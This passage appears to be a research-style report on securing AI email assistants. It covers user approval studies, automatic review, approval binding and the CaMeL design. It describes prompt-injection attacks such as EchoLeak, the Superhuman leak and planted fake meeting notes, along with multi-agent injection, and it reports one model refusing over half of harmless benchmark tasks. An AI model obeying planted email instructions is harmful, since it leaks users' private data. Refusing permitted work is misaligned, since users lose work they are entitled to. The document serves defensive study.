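The behaviour of Claude Code users fits that explanation but does not prove it. They approve 97% of individual requests, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. As the company says, most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate is not surprising. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that they pay more attention to one large decision than to many small ones. But a plan also gives people more to disagree with, and they may reject it only to ask for changes.

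Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. For these people, the alternative to automatic review may be no review at all, which makes automatic review much easier to justify.

The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show how often harm occurs across all sessions in each mode.

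### Would the result hold for email?

Anthropic says its published data are specific to Claude Code. It used the findings to strengthen auto mode in its other products, but the announcement gives no error rates for email. The Trajectory Labs evaluation, in which no attack got past auto mode, was also done on coding agents.

People would probably review emails better than the testers reviewed commands. Judging a shell command takes technical knowledge, but most people can judge a message to someone they know, written in their own voice. The user knows who Sam is, what the two of them agreed and whether the tone is right. They also have more at stake than a paid tester working on an invented project, and few people send 50 emails through an assistant in one sitting.

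Asking for approval less often would not be enough, though. Even early in their sessions, when fatigue should have been low, the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Those commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a harmful email can look ordinary. A wrong digit in an account number is easy to miss, and a familiar style may make a user less suspicious. Experiments with everyday users better show how carefully people read such requests.

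The automatic reviewer would probably do worse with email than with code. Anthropic's default rules for Claude Code describe recognisable dangers, such as mass deletion, disabled security logs and internal data going to an outside address. Sending data outside is unusual in a coding project but routine in email. The reviewer therefore has to decide whether particular information may go to a particular person, often from a request as short as "deal with my inbox".

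A message to someone the user knows is therefore likely to be easier for the user to judge but harder for the reviewer. The gap between 13.6% and 89% should be narrower for email, and people may even do better than the reviewer when spotting the only problem with a message depends on a fact that the reviewer lacks. Auto mode should still do better when an action clearly departs from the request, because it compares the two every time, even after many messages.

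### The case for keeping approval on

Auto is the default for individual subscribers, but Anthropic's advice favours manual approval for sending messages. The company tells Cowork users to closely monitor work with real consequences, including "messages sent as you", or to consider switching to Manual. Its safety page recommends Manual when mistakes would be hard to undo and gives sending messages as an example. Dartmouth College repeats this advice in *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*.

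Approval requests also give users a chance to catch mistakes that don't involve an attacker. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* points out that Claude may invent a fact, misunderstand a request or forward something the user never meant to share. Without an approval request, the recipient may discover the mistake before the user does.

Anthropic has recorded similar errors in its own coding work. In one case, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest name, which might have belonged to someone else. An email assistant could make the same mistake with two contacts called Sam. The reviewer might catch this, because its rules are meant to block actions on a target that the agent has guessed.

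Automatic review would have more trouble if the user said "Tell Sam the price we agreed" and Claude took the price from an outdated email. The recipient would be right and the user would have authorised the message, so only someone who remembered the agreed price could find the error. Anthropic's safety page says that users remain responsible for any message Claude sends for them, so the user would be responsible for the wrong price without having seen the message.

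Asking for approval is more worthwhile for email than for the many small commands in a coding session, because a short email takes a few seconds to read and can't be reliably recalled once sent. A user can set only the tools that send mail and create events to "Always ask" and leave everything else in Auto mode, so that there are few enough requests to read each one.

The drawback is that the user's answer then replaces the automated check, so no message gets both reviews. In the coding study, combining them would have gained almost nothing. There is more reason to combine them for email, because the user knows things the automated reviewer cannot, and the reviewer may catch a mismatch that a hurried user overlooks.

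## Experiments on how people decide what an assistant may do

Studies of coding commands tell us little about how an ordinary user would judge an email. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran an experiment closer to that situation. In August 2026, 113 people in the United States who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. Those who set rules in advance stopped fewer unrequested actions than those who were asked to approve or reject each action, mainly because most of their rules told the assistant to ask first, and when it asked, they said yes.

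### One day, 18 actions and three designs

The simulated assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven, called excess actions here, went beyond the request:

- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
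- reading private messages
- posting publicly that the user was travelling

There was no attacker in the experiment. The script simply had the assistant do more than the user wanted.

Yan compared three ways of controlling the assistant. In the first group, 34 people allowed or refused every action. In the second, 44 people had an automatic reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5, which let eight actions through and referred ten to the user, including all seven excess actions. In the third, 35 people set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

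The first two designs resemble those in commercial assistants. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five such assistants in May and June 2026. They found that users often had to choose between frequent approval requests and automatic review they could barely inspect or control.

| | Approve each action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess actions blocked | 60% (142 of 238) | 54% (166 of 308) | 40% (97 of 245) |
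| Excess actions approved when the user was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than per-action approval and 14.5 points less than automatic review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all the necessary actions, so the better results did not come from refusing everything.

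Yan first assigned people to groups at random, then recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone. Among the 94 original recruits, the gaps were slightly larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points.

### Why standing rules protected people less

The 35 people in the standing-rules group set 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Only the 26 "never" and "allow" rules settled a decision in advance.

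The "never" rules blocked 31 of the group's 245 excess actions, and the "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 led to approval requests, and people approved 133 of them. So people had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that ran.

One reason for choosing "ask" is that the categories were broad, so forbidding all sending would also stop the assistant from answering a dinner host. But breadth does not fully explain the choice. Every action involving private information was an excess action, so "never" would have blocked them all without stopping anything necessary, yet only 10 of the 35 people chose it. People did not know what would come up that day, so it was reasonable to leave the decision open.

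Many people also changed their minds when the request came. Before the task, Yan had asked everyone how they would handle similar examples. In 56 cases, someone in the standing-rules group had answered "never" to an example but set its category to "ask". They approved the matching excess action in 24 of those cases.

It is less clear why this group approved so many more requests than the others. Selection could explain part of the difference, since people who had chosen "never" received no request to refuse. But even if everyone would have refused every excess action that ran or was blocked without a request, the approval rate would still be 133 out of 245, or 54%, compared with 40% in the group that approved each action. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment did not test this. All three groups reported a strong sense of control,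 so feeling in control was a poor indicator of how well protected they were.

### The actions that sent or published something

Five of the 18 actions involved sending or publishing. Three were necessary: accepting the dinner invitation, messaging a roommate and inviting a colleague to a meeting. The other two, the call to the airport and the public post, were excess. In the standing-rules group, 31 of 35 people set this category to "ask".

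Most people approved the phone call, including 88% of those asked to approve each action, 84% of those with automatic review and all 31 people whose rule led to a request. Fewer approved the public post, with rates of 21%, 30% and 48%, respectively.

Yan counts approving the call as a failure to block because nobody had asked for it, but approving it was not necessarily a mistake, since the call was useful and harmless. Excluding the call, the approval rates for excess actions fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, so the pattern remains. The post is a better example of harm because it could tell strangers that the user's home is empty.

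A single rule for sending treats a reply to a dinner host the same as a public post. Yan suggests that software could propose narrower rules based on what the user does. After the user approves several messages to the same person, it might offer to allow messages to that person while still asking about anyone new. Varonis proposed a similar rule for first messages.

The automatic reviewer did tell them apart, letting the three necessary messages through and referring the call and the post to the user. But none of the five actions contained a wrong address or a false statement, so the experiment cannot show whether people or the reviewer would notice one bad detail in an otherwise reasonable email.

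### When each step is allowed but the result is not

Some harmful messages look fine even to a careful reader. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hostile text in a supplier's note causes the assistant to copy the full invoice data into a report, and the assistant then asks the user to approve sending the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary. The user can spot the problem only by connecting the attachment with the earlier copying step and the original instruction.

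Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether a better approval screen helps people make that connection. In a study published in November 2026, 80 unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, for a total of 960 decisions. Half the requests violated the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

- a short description of the next action
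- the action's exact details
- the details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps in order
- the same facts, with related steps linked and one statement of their combined effect

| Screen | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
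| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two screens contained the same facts, so comparing them tests the value of organising that information. After adjustment, the combined-effect screen led to 7.9 percentage points fewer bad approvals than the log, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The combined-effect screen may therefore have made no difference to people's decisions, though they made them about five seconds faster than with the log.

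People using the combined-effect screen, which performed best, still approved 29 of 120 bad requests and refused 17 of 120 legitimate ones. When the violation depended on several linked steps, that screen gave no advantage over the log, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either one. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one statement is too compressed for these cases and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step explanation.

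The volunteers also always received correct statements. In a separate test, the software meant to generate these statements detected 107 of 120 violations, so a real user would sometimes get no warning. A screen that is usually right could make people less careful when it is wrong, but the study did not test this. It also had only 20 users for each screen.

The same software was more effective when it blocked actions itself. With a small open model as the assistant, harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs under attack, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting software block clear violations and asking people about cases where its evidence is incomplete.

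### Why the coding results look so different

Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of bad requests even with the short description. In Yan's experiment, people who approved each action blocked 60% of the excess actions. The 1,053 testers in Anthropic's coding study refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

People made at most 18 decisions in the two newer experiments, whereas Anthropic says its coding product can ask developers for dozens or hundreds a day. But fatigue from frequent requests cannot explain most of the gap in performance, because the coding testers did poorly even early in a session.

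Bad requests were also much more common in the newer experiments. They made up 7 of 18 actions in one and half of all requests in the other, while each tester in the coding study saw only one dangerous command. Bad requests are probably rare in a real inbox too, and people who keep finding problems have a reason to keep looking, so the newer experiments may make users seem more vigilant than they would be in everyday use.

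The kind of harm probably matters too. "Post publicly that you're going traveling" is easier to understand than a shell command, but several of the excess actions were only mildly unwelcome. A person may approve a $12 insurance policy because they want it, so the refusal rates do not measure quite the same skill.

The participants also differed. A chart that Willison (2026) discusses calls the coding testers paid developers, but people with technical experience do not always read permission requests carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users of AI agents said they read such requests carefully, and 13 said they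 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

Salerno and colleagues found that 58.9% of these practitioners would never grant an agent access to email or other personal information. Yan's participants did not have this choice, because the assistant in the simulation already had access.

The most important difference is that Anthropic's automatic reviewer could block a command, while the one in Yan's experiment could only refer an action to the user. Yan's reviewer flagged all seven excess actions, but people then approved 46% of them. If it had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all seven, along with three necessary actions: booking the ride, discarding a promotional email and deleting a duplicate itinerary. The results therefore show how much protection can be lost when a model raises a concern and a person makes the final decision. They do not show that people judge better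 than a model.

### What an approval request for a message should contain

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) criticises products that ask "Allow this action?" with no context, because users can only guess. The information users need before approving a message depends on how that message could go wrong.

The approval request should show the full address of every recipient, including those blind-copied. A display name is not enough, since Pinchy sent customer records to an outsider who used a colleague's name. Marking addresses the user has never written to would make them easier to spot.

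The approval request should also include the full text of the message and let the user open each attachment, because a summary may leave out the wrong price or the harmful extra sentence. If the assistant created an attachment, the request should list the material the assistant used, since the file name would not have revealed the invoice data.

The approval request should also show what prompted the message by quoting the user's own instruction and identifying any email that led the assistant to write it. The user could then distinguish what they had asked for from what somebody else wanted. This would help them catch a resignation letter written in place of an out-of-office reply, or a message based on a stranger's false claim that the user had given permission.

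Finally, the software should produce this information from the actual message and its own records, not from the assistant's account of them. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, October 2026) found that language models acting as approvers caught 98% of bad requests when trusted software generated the approval card from the actual action, compared with 30% when it did not.

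For "Reply to Sam and set up a meeting", the two requests might contain the following:

| | Email to Sam | Calendar invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | Sam's full address, Priya's as a copy, and "no blind copies" | Every guest's full address, and anyone else who can read the event's details |
| What it says | The subject and the complete reply | The title, date, time zone, location and complete description |
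| Files | The agenda, ready to open | Any linked files, and who can open them |
| What prompted it | The user's request and Sam's email | The user's request and the message that proposed the time |
| What approval will do | Send one email | Create one event and email all its guests |

The assistant needs to ask for separate approval of the invitation, because a user who has approved a reply saying "Tuesday works" has not approved the invitation's guest list or description. In Miggo's attack, a list of who could read the new event would have shown the user why its description mattered.

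### Tying approval to one exact message

Even a good approval request is of little use if the message can change after the user approves it. The approval therefore has to apply only to that exact message, and only once.

Online payments in the European Union already work this way. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a payment that requires strong authentication needs a code specific to its amount and payee. The bank or other payment provider must tell the payer both and protect the information on the screen from alteration. It may accept the code only once, and any change to the amount or payee makes the code invalid.

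The EU's banking regulator, the EBA, has explained that the regulation requires a result but doesn't specify the technical method. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that a new package of payment laws is due for a final parliamentary vote, provisionally on 14 December 2026. Most of it will not apply until late 2028 or 2029.

For email, the software could bind an approval in four steps:

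1. It saves a fixed copy of the recipients, subject, text and attachments, and computes a hash of everything in it.
2. It creates the approval request from that copy.
3. When the user approves, it records the approval together with the hash.
4. Just before sending, it computes the hash again. It sends the message only if the two hashes match, and then marks the approval as used.

If the assistant later adds a recipient or corrects a sentence, the hashes no longer match and the user has to approve the new version. The hash should cover each attachment's contents as well as its name. A link is harder to bind, because the linked file may change after the message is sent.

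An invitation's hash should cover the guests, time, location, description and notification setting. Moving the meeting or adding a guest would then require a new approval, as it should, because the change may send another email in the user's name.

The payment rule also allows standing permissions. A payer can create a list of trusted payees. Adding a payee requires strong authentication, but the provider may then skip it for payments to that payee. An email assistant could have a list of approved recipients on the same terms, as long as the assistant could not edit the list. But a message to an approved recipient can still have unsafe contents, and signed mandates, which fix such permissions in advance, have the same problem.

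Binding ensures that the user gets what they approved, but it doesn't prevent them from approving something unwise. All 133 excess actions that people approved under their "ask" rules could have happened even with perfect binding.

### Drafts, delayed sending and batch review

A product can also change the point at which the user reviews a message. The stakes are highest just before delivery, because a sent email cannot be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts assistants' actions into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. Deliberately sending content to outsiders counts as irreversible in this scheme, even if someone can later delete the stored message, because the recipient may already have read it.

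Drafts are safer because nothing is sent if the user does nothing, and the user can correct the text before sending it. However, a draft may not show what prompted the message, so the assistant's software would have to show that separately. The user should also reread the draft just before sending it, because an assistant with permission to manage drafts could have changed it since the user last read it.

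A calendar event without guests is roughly equivalent to an email draft, because the user can check the details before adding people. But anyone who can already read the user's calendar may see the event's description, so the assistant should not put sensitive information there until the user has reviewed it.

Unlike approval, delayed sending lets a message go out unless the user cancels it. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, but an email is reversible only until the countdown ends. The delay offers no protection if the assistant works in the background and nobody is watching. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. By that standard, a delay is useful as a second chance to cancel an approved email, but it is a poor replacement for approval.

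Invitations could easily get too little review under such a scheme. Waghmare and Sufi judge an action that sends notifications only incidentally by whether the underlying change can be undone. A calendar event can be deleted, so an invitation might seem reversible even after every guest has read its description. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary between incidental notification and intended disclosure needs clearer guidance. It is safer for an assistant to treat any invitation with guests as a sent message.

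Batch review saves up several messages for the user to approve in one sitting. It interrupts the user less often, and nothing goes out without the user's approval. But the user may approve the whole batch after reading only the first few messages. Waghmare and Sufi's own research is a small cautionary example. Sufi approved AI-suggested ratings for 139 software tools in batches, and they later found errors among the suggestions. One suggested rating didn't account for a tool's ability to write its output to a file.

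Payments have a similar problem, since a single batch might contain thousands of account numbers, according to a question submitted to the EBA. For batches, the payment rule binds the code to the total amount and the specified payees. Ten emails have no total that a user could check instead of reading them, so a batch screen should show each message in full, bind a separate approval to each one and let the user reject one without delaying the rest.

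Some products ask the user to approve a plan instead. From a plan such as "reply to Sam, then invite Sam and Priya", the user can decide whether the assistant should contact them, but hasn't yet read what it will write. Approving routine replies in a batch at the end of the day may be enough, but a message about a meeting that afternoon needs its own approval request.

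## CaMeL: limiting where an email's contents can go

As the attacks on Gemini showed, information can leave a mailbox without the assistant sending any message. EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711), let a stranger take a user's data with a single email. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, call it a "zero-click" attack because the user did not have to click anything. The email got past Microsoft's classifier for hostile text and made Copilot put private data into a web address. Loading that address sent the data to the attacker's server. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, reports that Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and that a fix was out by June.

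The assistant in the email app Superhuman had a similar flaw. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, a hostile email could make the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, to the attacker's Google Form. In *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, Willison traces the leak to a rule that let the app load images from a Google domain. Google Forms uses the same domain and stores data included in a web address. Superhuman has also fixed this flaw.

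Neither attack would have triggered a request to approve outgoing mail. Email is only one way for data to leave, and Miggo's attack on Gemini used another, a calendar event. A developer can block these routes one at a time as researchers find them, or can restrict where data from a given source may go, regardless of which tool would send it.

### Planning before reading the mail

CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", takes the second approach. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind. It has three parts:

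- A planning model receives the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program, in a restricted version of the programming language Python, that lists the steps needed.
- A reading model processes emails and other outside text. It has no tools and can only return an answer, such as a name or a date.
- An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it, and it checks a policy before each tool call.

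The labels are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's name. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy as a small function that receives the proposed tool call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

The first two parts come from a design that Willison proposed in 2023. The CaMeL paper uses a request to send someone a document to demonstrate a flaw in that design. Willison accepts that the flaw exists in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

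### Sending Bob the document

The user asks, "Can you send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting?" and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the name of the document. In the paper the notes are a file. Suppose instead that a colleague emailed them. An ordinary run would go like this:

1. The planning model writes a program that finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it. The model doesn't know the name or the address yet, so it uses placeholders.
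2. The interpreter finds the notes and labels them as text from an email.
3. The reading model receives the notes and returns the document's name and an address. The interpreter accepts the address only if it has the form of an email address, and labels both values as derived from the email.
4. The interpreter fetches the document from the user's files and labels it with the people who may read it.
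5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the policy. Suppose this permits sending only to a trusted recipient who may read the document. Bob meets both conditions, so the document goes out without an approval request.

Suppose an attacker sends an email that looks like the meeting notes but gives the attacker's address as Bob's. The program from step 1 stays the same, because the planning model never receives the email. In step 2, the interpreter retrieves the false notes. In step 3, the notes may fool the reading model completely, so that it returns the attacker's address, but the reading model cannot send anything. The interpreter then fetches the document as before, but in step 5 it finds that the recipient is neither trusted nor permitted to read the document, so it blocks the message or asks the user.

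Willison's two-model design would have sent the document to the attacker, because it lacked the labels and the final check. The labels also make an approval request more informative, since the interpreter has a record that the address came from an email and not from the user's contacts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer doesn't receive the emails, so it couldn't reliably determine where the address came from.

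The same check would stop the real Bob if he had a new address. The software can detect an unfamiliar address but can't determine whether it is genuine, so the user has to decide.

CaMeL makes this check only when the program reaches the sending step. *CaMeLoT* adds a check before any tool runs. It converts the program into a model of every path execution could take, and tests that model against rules such as "never send a direct message to an untrusted recipient". If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path and can repair the program, for instance by adding an approval step. The method may reject some safe programs because it has to simplify loops.

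### What the design guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define CaMeL's central guarantee as control-flow integrity, meaning that the assistant can take only actions in a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. Unlike the resistance a model learns in training, this guarantee does not depend on how persuasive an email is. A plan for an out-of-office reply contains no step for writing to the chief executive, so the planted email in OpenAI's Atlas demonstration could not have added one. Nor could an email make the assistant save a false note about its user if the plan had no step for saving notes.

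A hostile email can still influence what happens within the plan. Suppose the plan is to send Sam the contract if he accepts the price, and a reminder if he doesn't. An email with a false acceptance would make the assistant send the contract. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this "branch steering", because the attacker chooses among branches the planning model has already written.

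False content is a more common problem for email. If the plan is to summarise a supplier's message, a false price in it will appear in the summary. Kang, Xiang and colleagues point out in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (2025) that rules about actions offer little protection against misinformation or a phishing link in an email summary, because the assistant does exactly what the user asked.

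Stopping data from reaching the wrong person is a separate guarantee, and it depends on the labels and the policy. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contains computer-checked proofs for a small example in which an assistant replies to an email while holding private notes. With two models and no labels, the reading model can quote the notes in the reply. Adding labels blocks the reply, whatever the reading model does, but an attacker who could see the contents of blocked messages would still learn about the notes.

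The labels also have to account for choices the program makes. Suppose a program sets its answer to "no" and changes it to "yes" if the private notes mention a merger. If they don't, the answer stays "no" and may keep its trusted label, even though it reveals that the notes don't mention a merger. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies this gap in CaMeL's tracking. One such answer reveals very little, but an attacker who obtained many could piece together more. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to close the gap.

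### The screen as an exit

CaMeL might not have stopped the Superhuman leak. To summarize recent mail, its plan would be to fetch the mail, pass it to the reading model and display the result. The reading model could process the hostile email together with private ones and put the private emails' contents into a web address in the summary. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), CaMeL does not inspect the final output shown to the user. If the app automatically loaded an image from that address, it would leak the data even though the plan had no step for sending anything. The app therefore needs a limit on what it displays, such as Google's rule that Gemini does not load images from outside addresses.

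*Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises the assumption that the user's own request is safe. A user may copy text from a phishing message into the request, and the planning model would treat it as trusted.

### When one assistant instructs another

The guarantee can fail when several assistants work together, even if each of them uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three assistants, all running on GPT-5.2. One took the user's request, another read a database of job applicants, and the third sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to Julie on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the researchers planted a hostile instruction in the database.

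The first assistant correctly treated the database text as untrusted and never showed it to its planning model. But it put the summary into its instruction to the messaging assistant, whose planning model accepted the whole instruction as the user's request. The messaging assistant sent the summary to Julie and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this by giving assistants two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving assistant's planning model cannot read. OpenClaw's reader agent needs the same separation if it passes its summaries to the main assistant as instructions.

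### What CaMeL costs on AgentDojo

In 2024, Debenedetti and other researchers published AgentDojo, one of the benchmarks Liu used to compare detectors. It has 97 ordinary tasks, which are combined with planted instructions to make 629 attack cases. The CaMeL paper states that the design "effectively solves" AgentDojo, which is fair for the attacks but not for the ordinary tasks.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on the 57 chat, banking and travel tasks, using attacks that adapted over several rounds to whichever defence was in place.

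| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attack success rate without CaMeL | Attack success rate with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

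CaMeL stopped an attack that otherwise succeeded about half the time against GPT-4o-mini. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it lowered the task completion rate by almost 30 percentage points, although the attack succeeded only 1.8% of the time without it. That loss isn't justified for a low-risk task, but a stronger attacker could succeed more often, while CaMeL's limit on added actions would still hold.

All five are small or inexpensive models, and these tasks leave out AgentDojo's mail and calendar applications. Peters-Gill and colleagues included those applications in a version that divides all 97 tasks among cooperating assistants. With CaMeL in each assistant, the completion rate fell from 86.6% to 73.2% for GPT-5.5 and from 78.4% to 38.1% for the older GPT-4.1. Claude Fable 5 refused more than half of the harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the test environment with attacks. On the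 45 tasks it accepted, its rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

Stronger models therefore seem to lose less, presumably because they write better plans. But Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off all the data policies, so these figures measure only the loss from planning in advance. A policy that blocked unfamiliar recipients would interrupt more tasks. The test is also a poor measure of how much CaMeL protects GPT-5.5, since none of the benchmark's fixed attacks worked on that model even without CaMeL.

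Most of the failures occurred because the assistant learned only after reading a result that it needed an extra step. An ordinary assistant can add the step, but CaMeL can follow only the paths in its program. The problem is worse for an assistant that operates webmail through a browser, because the plan has to anticipate what might appear on every screen. Foerster and colleagues found that such plans contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with about five for AgentDojo. Their version of CaMeL kept at most 57% of the leading models' performance on a test of computer use.

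The choice of policy also affects how many ordinary tasks an assistant can complete. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two policies on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, and the agent completed 62.5% of the ordinary tasks under one and 33.2% under the other. Debenedetti and colleagues list the work of writing and updating these policies among CaMeL's main limitations. Willison doubts that ordinary users should have to think about security policies at all, and hopes for well-chosen defaults.

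### Simpler limits on sending

A developer can get part of this protection without a planning model or labels. The simplest rule is a list of approved recipients, which the software checks before sending each message. This check would have stopped Pinchy from sending the customer records to "Dan".

Another option is to let the assistant reply only to people already in the conversation. This needs no list, and a hostile email cannot redirect the reply to a new address. But if the attacker started the conversation, the reply goes to the attacker and may contain private information from elsewhere in the mailbox. Preventing that would require the software to track which conversation each piece of information came from, as CaMeL does.

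| Rule | A hostile email supplies a new recipient | The assistant is replying to the attacker | The right person receives false content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved recipients only | Stops the message | Stops the message, unless the attacker is on the list | No protection |
| Replies only within a conversation | Stops the message | No protection | No protection |
| CaMeL with a policy on who may read each item | Stops the message or asks the user | Stops a reply that contains private data | No protection |

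If Bob and Carol are both on the recipient list, a hostile email could still redirect Bob's document to Carol. CaMeL could stop this if the document's label did not include Carol.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a way to choose among such limits. It builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta" and recommends that an assistant working without supervision have no more than two of the three properties within one session. Meta widens the last property, sending information out, to cover any change the assistant can make, so the rule also applies to an assistant that deletes a meeting or accepts an offer, even if no data leaks.

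Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which has all three properties. The developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or require a person to check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient. The last option is the most practical for a real email assistant, because the assistant can still read all the user's mail.

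Applying that limit only to email would leave open the route that EchoLeak used. Another of Meta's examples, a travel assistant, also limits web requests. The assistant may open web addresses that trusted sources returned, but not ones it constructed itself. This closes the route because the stolen data has to be part of the address.

Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent an assistant from making mistakes or including misinformation in its answers. Meta also expects the rule to be a poor fit for some popular uses, such as background work.

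### Requests that depend on what an email asks

The strongest objection to CaMeL is that much useful email work consists of doing what emails ask. If a user says "Do what this email asks", the planning model cannot write a plan without reading the email. Showing it the email would let the sender decide what the assistant does, which the separation is meant to prevent.

How serious this is depends on how much the user's request leaves open. Ma and colleagues sort requests into three kinds. A fully specified request gives the action and all its details. A "param-open" request gives the action but leaves a detail to outside text, as when the user asks the assistant to pay a bill whose amount is in a file. "Send Bob the document he requested" is also param-open. An "action-open" request leaves the action itself to outside text. CaMeL can handle the first two kinds.

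In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem is hard to see in AgentDojo because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the assistant to change its plan partway through. They built 60 tasks in shopping, software development and daily life that all require such changes and include helpful instructions in outside text. With CaMeL, four models completed none of these tasks. Without it, GPT-4o completed 53.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 51.7%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 60.0% and Llama 3.3 70B 10.0%.

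The result confirms the objection for tasks of this kind, but it doesn't show how common such tasks are in a real inbox. Li and colleagues designed every task so that a fixed plan would fail. They also ruled out the most obvious remedy by telling the assistants to finish without asking the user to confirm anything.

Kang and colleagues argue that the only secure way to carry out a to-do list from an email is for the user to mark that text as trusted. Microsoft researchers have built an assistant that lets users do this. It extends FIDES, a design from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Like CaMeL, FIDES hides untrusted text from the planning model, but it lets the model choose one step at a time. The model may open a hidden email, but the software then treats its later decisions as influenced by untrusted text and restricts what it can do.

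In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let the assistant ask the user to endorse an email before opening it. If the email lists ten tasks, the user answers once instead of approving ten actions. Their assistant also knows the policies in advance and tries to plan around them. On AgentDojo, these changes cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

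Fewer requests should reduce approval fatigue, but each answer then matters more. If one of the ten tasks in an email is hostile, a user who endorses the email authorises the hostile task along with the other nine. Kolluri and colleagues counted requests in runs without attacks and assumed that the user would approve them, so they did not test whether people notice a hostile task.

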